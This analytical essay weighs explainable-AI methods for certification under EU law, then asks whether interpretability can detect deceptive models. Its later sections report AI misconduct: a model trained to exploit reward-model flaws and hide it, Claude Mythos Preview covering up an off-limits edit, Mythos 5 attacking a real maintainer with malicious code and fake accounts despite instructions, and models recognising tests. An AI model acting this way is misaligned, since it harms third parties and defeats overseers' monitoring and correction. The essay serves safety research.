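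This difficulty does apply to explanations of single decisions, since a heatmap for one X-ray is little help in predicting how the model will handle another. A description of what a component does is more useful because it can be used to predict behaviour on new cases. If a network treats plasters as a sign that a lesion is harmless, adding a plaster to a photograph of a melanoma should make the network more likely to miss the cancer, and a tester can try this before anyone approves the product. In the ox audit, a prediction of this kind largely held up when the cues were combined, but the repair suggested by the melanoma audit largely failed. An auditor therefore has reason to rely on such descriptions only once they have predicted test results, and by then most of the evidence comes from the tests themselves.

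After-the-fact explanations fit more naturally after something has gone wrong. The white paper quotes transport specialists who want them for analysing malfunctions and settling liability after a road accident. They also expect explanations to support the safety case a manufacturer presents before approval, so the white paper's examples go beyond its stated limit.

### From "future work" to the auditor's desk

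Samek returned to certification, which the 2019 chapter had left open, by contributing to two white papers on auditable AI, published in 2021 and 2022 by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the association of its technical inspection bodies (VdTÜV) and Fraunhofer HHI. Both treat explanation as one part of a larger audit. According to the first, which also covers deliberate attacks, formal verification and standards, audit tools and standards were not ready for practical use. The second proposes a "certification readiness matrix" for recording how well auditors can examine each aspect of a system at each stage of its life.

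By 2025, auditors had become one of the intended audiences for explanations. Samek and Schmid's white paper describes seven typical users of XAI, including Akira, who certifies and audits AI systems. The others include a model architect, a product manager and a consumer.

The specialists whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 were more reserved. They reported using XAI successfully to find errors, check whether a model was plausible and understand data. One group expected XAI to matter little for certification, either because certifiers could set performance thresholds instead or because XAI methods would never be robust enough for complex systems. The other group, which included many who had used XAI successfully, wanted it to be one small piece of evidence for certification, alongside testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a certain property).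 Almost all thought that nobody could truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies.

Two of them raised a problem for auditors like Akira. Certifiers have so far checked whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, but assumed that the evidence itself is correct. An explanation method can produce wrong evidence even when the manufacturer is honest. So either the manufacturer must guarantee that the explanation is correct, which Fresz and colleagues think is hardly possible at present, or certifiers must learn enough about XAI to examine how the explanation was produced.

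The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks in the German-speaking countries, so the study cannot show how common these views are. But people who work on XAI have reason to overstate its importance, so their caution carries more weight. Fresz and colleagues also find some support for using explanation in certification. They point to ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, which recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data or on artefacts, and they say the result could serve as a pass-or-fail criterion.

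*AI Certification*, a later summary by Fresz, Brajovic and Huber, concludes that certifiers will rely mainly on analysing how developers built a system. XAI can help identify biases, but it cannot fully establish whether a model is safe to use.

### What the AI Act requires

The term "explainable AI" does not appear in the EU's AI Act, as Samek and Schmid point out. Yet the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, justifies it partly by the fact that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision.

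Article 13 covers high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or score credit. Providers must design these systems to be transparent enough that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe any technical means the system has of providing information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and interpret its output correctly.

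To meet these duties, a provider might use heatmaps, concept labels, clear documentation, known error rates or a warning when the system is uncertain. Neither article obliges anyone to establish what a neuron encodes. Dreyer and colleagues write that the Act underlines the need for transparency and conformity assessment, and infer that people urgently need to understand and validate a model's individual components. That may be good engineering advice, but it does not follow from the Act.

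The Act also does not always require an outside certifier. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. An independent auditor would see an explanation of such a system only if the provider hired the auditor or an authority investigated.

The vague wording worries people who have to apply it. For *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) interviewed eight of the 50 experts in law, compliance and technology they had approached. Several complained that the Act does not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable, and some feared that companies would produce superficial explanations just to satisfy it. Two also said that making a system more interpretable reduces its accuracy. Replacing a complex model with a simpler one may do so, but a post hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged.

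### What individuals can demand

EU law is more explicit about explanations for people affected by a decision. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice ruled on the article's meaning in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. As Samek and Schmid summarise the ruling, the customer has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data to reach the result.

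The Court added that a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. This largely supports Samek and Müller's 2019 reading of the GDPR. But a company can learn how a different income would have changed a credit score by rerunning the model, without looking inside it. The ruling also requires the company to describe what the system actually did, so a merely reassuring explanation would not comply.

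The AI Act also provides a right to explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the output of a listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. In a commentary published by AlgoSoc before the Act was adopted, the author questions what Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but still expects it to be useful. Article 86 can apply when a person makes the decision based on an AI system's output, whereas the GDPR right centres on decisions made solely by automated means.

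The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That is a BLUE XAI purpose. A rejected applicant may learn that income counted against them and have good grounds for an appeal, while the bank still does not know whether its model is sound.

### What applies in December 2026

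The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of these uses. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

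The omnibus did not change the starting date of Article 86, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives as 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and under the omnibus the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk will not apply until December 2027. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then. The GDPR right does not depend on this timetable.

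One reason for the postponement was that the harmonised standards were late. These standards turn the Act's general requirements into specific technical ones, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus's changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels has merely bought itself time.

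The only finished standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. Its focus on how a company works fits Fresz, Brajovic and Huber's expectation that certifiers will mainly examine development processes. The standards still to come will largely determine whether providers must also show what their models base decisions on.

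## Does the argument reach models that might pursue goals of their own?

A classifier that relies on a watermark does not try to hide that reliance, but alignment researchers also have to consider models that might. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Alignment researchers who use interpretability want to know whether a capable model has an objective its developers did not intend, deceives people, or behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested.

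A model's outward behaviour is weak evidence of whether it pursues goals of its own. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he says the answers may teach you something but are obviously unreliable. Samek makes a similar complaint about test scores, but a Clever Hans predictor passes a test because the test happens to contain the spurious cue it relies on, whereas a deceptive model could pass because it recognised the test.

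### From a watermark to a goal

Testers can identify the watermark a horse classifier relies on, cut it out of the picture and see the classifier fail. They can't do the same with an unintended goal, because it isn't part of any input. Such a goal might lead a model to give an honest answer in one conversation and a false one in the next, so researchers have to look for a pattern across many situations. A heatmap of a single answer would show which words in the prompt contributed to it, but those words might look sensible.

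Samek's checks also tend to measure a model against a standard. In an interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, he gives the example of checking whether a skin cancer model follows dermatologists' ABCDE rule. No profession has a comparable list of the concepts an honest general-purpose assistant should use. An auditor who tried to write one, as SemanticLens requires, would find it difficult because a model needs a concept of deception to summarise a fraud trial or write a thriller. Finding that concept inside the model therefore proves little, and the auditor would have to show that it influences what the model tells its users.

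An image classifier gives the same output for the same pixels, whether or not it is being tested. But many language models now work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running programs and using websites. An agent can detect signs that it is being tested and act differently. This is a reason to examine a model's internal activity, which it may have less control over than its answers. Developers could lose this advantage if they kept retraining a model until an internal warning sign disappeared, since they might only teach it to do the same thing in a form their tools miss.

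A diagnosis is one output, while an agent may produce many thousands of words and commands before anyone looks at the result. Researchers can apply an attribution method such as LRP to any of these outputs, but they first have to decide which one matters, and each step may look harmless even when the steps together are harmful.

### How far Samek has moved towards these questions

Samek divides the history of XAI into three waves. Researchers first explained single decisions, then studied what individual neurons encode, and now try to understand whole models systematically. He told Plattform Lernende Systeme that the second wave's methods, including concept relevance propagation, form the basis of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to identify the internal features and circuits a network uses to compute its outputs.

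Amodei gives a different history, though he admits that his own career influences it. He starts with Chris Olah, who worked on image models at Google and OpenAI and found neurons that detect cars or wheels. At Anthropic, Olah and others turned to language models and found that most neurons responded to a jumble of words and concepts, a problem Samek's group has also found in image networks. They made progress with sparse autoencoders, which find combinations of neurons, called features, that each stand for a single concept. Whichever tradition deserves the credit, the two share methods and difficulties.

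*Model Science*, the 2025 paper by Biecek and Samek, proposes a discipline that studies trained models in their own right. It has four pillars:

- verification, which asks whether a model works
- explanation, which asks how it works
- control, which asks how it should work and changes it accordingly
- interface, which covers how people explore and question it

Biecek and Samek treat alignment as part of control, which they see as the natural next step once developers know what is wrong and why. They list the main alignment training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, and credit them with reducing toxic and invented output.

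Biecek and Samek mostly discuss deception as something people do to models. In one example, subtle changes to a picture can fool a bird classifier into explaining the bird by comparing it with cars. In another, customers misstate their mileage to get cheaper insurance. The paper's two highest levels of evaluation test a model against such adversaries, who are always outside the model and have limited access to its internal structure at the first level and full access at the second. Biecek and Samek come closer to alignment researchers' concern when they cite evidence that language models adapt their style to a reader's personality, which can produce manipulative text that goes unnoticed. They do not discuss a model that conceals an objective.

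The successor paper, *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026), has Samek among its six authors. It drops the interface pillar and adds one on how training or adapting a model affects its behaviour. Its four perspectives are "Verify, Explore, Steer, Refine", and under "Refine" it discusses emergent misalignment. Other researchers found this effect when they trained language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to programming.

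Biecek and colleagues also answer the objection that enough testing could make a model safe without anyone understanding how it works. They reply that testers can cover only the conditions they anticipate, and that without mechanistic understanding, nobody can tell a model that is "genuinely aligned" from one that has learned to recognise tests and adjust its behaviour to them.

This premise fills a gap in Samek's 2019 argument, at least for one kind of fault. If a model can detect every test, more tests of the same kind will not expose the fault. But real models may recognise some tests and miss others, and testers can make their scenarios more realistic, so the claim that behaviour can never show whether a model has such a fault is too strong. Biecek and colleagues offer no experiment to support it. They also acknowledge that researchers lack the ground truth needed to verify explanations,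 and that people often change a model's behaviour through its features without understanding why this works. Their argument gives a reason to want mechanistic understanding but does not show that current methods provide it.

Neither paper estimates how likely a deceptive model is or how much harm it could do. We can't infer Samek's view of catastrophic risk from that omission.

### Looking for a hidden objective

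Anthropic has directly tested whether auditors can find a deliberately hidden objective. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others described the test in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They built on a known weakness of training. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score well with a second network, called a reward model. If the reward model has a flaw, the language model can learn to exploit it.

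The team first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 such flaws, for example that reward models rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents. That makes its fault more like a goal than like a classifier's reliance on a watermark, because the model had learned to produce whatever its training indicated reward models would rate highly, rather than a single regularity.

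Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, conversations that probed the model, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams had the training data as well as the model's internals, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of interpretability from that of access to the data. Amodei claims only that some of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools.

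The audit also suggests that Samek's experience could apply to reward models. Biecek and colleagues describe the exploitation of these models as finding shortcuts that raise the score without genuine improvement, which is very close to what a Clever Hans predictor does. A reward model is a network that gives one score to one input, so the methods Samek helped to develop could be applied to it with little change. Developers could look for words that raise the score for no good reason, remove them, and see whether the score falls. That would catch some flaws before a language model learned to exploit them, but it would not show what the language model had already learned.

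Success in the audit is weak evidence of how often auditors would miss an objective nobody had planted. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found roughly three percent at most. His long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would very probably detect lying, power-seeking and many other problems. He would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal for 2027 is to detect most model problems reliably with interpretability.

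Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In his May 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that current tools capture a model's internal activity only approximately. Researchers who find no sign of deception therefore cannot tell whether the model is honest or their tools missed something. Nanda does not think behavioural tests are reliable enough either, and he favours using interpretability as one of several imperfect defences.

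Nanda's view is compatible with Anthropic's goal for 2027, because a method could detect most problems and still miss a deceptive model, the most important case. Nanda also identifies a gap that Samek's work shares. Lapuschkin and colleagues could not rule out undiscovered watermarks, just as alignment researchers cannot yet rule out hidden objectives in a model, so it would be unfair to hold only Samek to that standard.

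Researchers have since examined a model's internal features during misbehaviour that nobody had planted. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news article in Transformer, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit something that should have been off limits, then removed the evidence and described this as tidying up. Features that researchers had associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active at the time. A tool that translates internal activity into ordinary language labelled the step a "cleanup to avoid detection". According to Transformer, Anthropic emphasised that such cover-ups were extremely rare.

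Here the internal evidence helped to choose between two interpretations of the same action, which a log of commands might not have done. But a feature labelled "concealment" could also be active because the model was processing the topic of deleted traces, whatever its goal. A stronger test would be to suppress the feature and see whether the model still hid what it had done. Interpreting internal evidence correctly matters more if a model can reason without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the same model lists "opaque reasoning" and "secret keeping" among the capabilities relevant to its risk assessment.

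### The Mythos 5 incident

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody yet had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking from truly real-world settings. Fifteen months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

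In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent was relying on, replacing wording that presented real people as simulated and adding up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and not part of the exercise. Then they either let the agent continue in a simulation or asked it direct questions.

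Once given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But its conduct did not change, and with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the team also added a section with an instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Attribution might help explain this gap between answers and conduct by showing whether the clarifications contributed to the agent's next step but were outweighed by something else, or didn't contribute. Developers would want to know which, because the two faults may need different repairs. But such a result would only suggest an explanation to test. The investigators had already run a more decisive test by changing the text and observing what the agent did.

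Inspecting components could help more with the model's stated reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant suggested the maintainer was not human, though many human programmers keep such files. This argument appeared in 90 percent of Mythos 5's answers to that question. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, a pattern the team calls "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did.

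Their evidence is the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions. They acknowledge that both come from the model under investigation and that it is unclear how to verify them. Suppose researchers had a well-tested feature inside the model that distinguishes real people from fictional ones. If it marked the maintainer as real while the agent wrote that the maintainer was simulated, the written argument would look like a pretext. If it marked the maintainer as fictional, the error would seem to be in the model's internal representation as well as its text. It would be hard to show that the feature still means the same thing late in a long run, when the model is under pressure to finish a task.

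The investigators also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs. Among later Anthropic models, the rate was 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But those models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the improvement reflects better alignment, better recognition of tests, or both. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet.

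Biecek and colleagues think mechanistic understanding is indispensable in this situation. Researchers could look for the features that represent being tested, suppress them, and run the scenarios again. If the attacks came back, recognition of the test would explain at least part of the improvement. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might still recognize the test without anyone noticing. In the melanoma audit, switching off the neurons that researchers had linked to a fault left most of the fault in place.

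Other questions about the incident have answers outside the network. Whether the attack was authorised depends on the instructions, and whether the maintainer was a real person is a fact about the world. Learning how often agents behave this way requires running them many times. Discovering the incident didn't require an explanation method either. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems.

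It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 was pursuing a goal of its own. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably trying to complete the task it had been given, though they say this is hard to analyse. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let the model finish, whether or not the evidence supported it. If so, the fault began as the kind of shortcut Samek has studied for years. The investigators could not test that explanation because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model.
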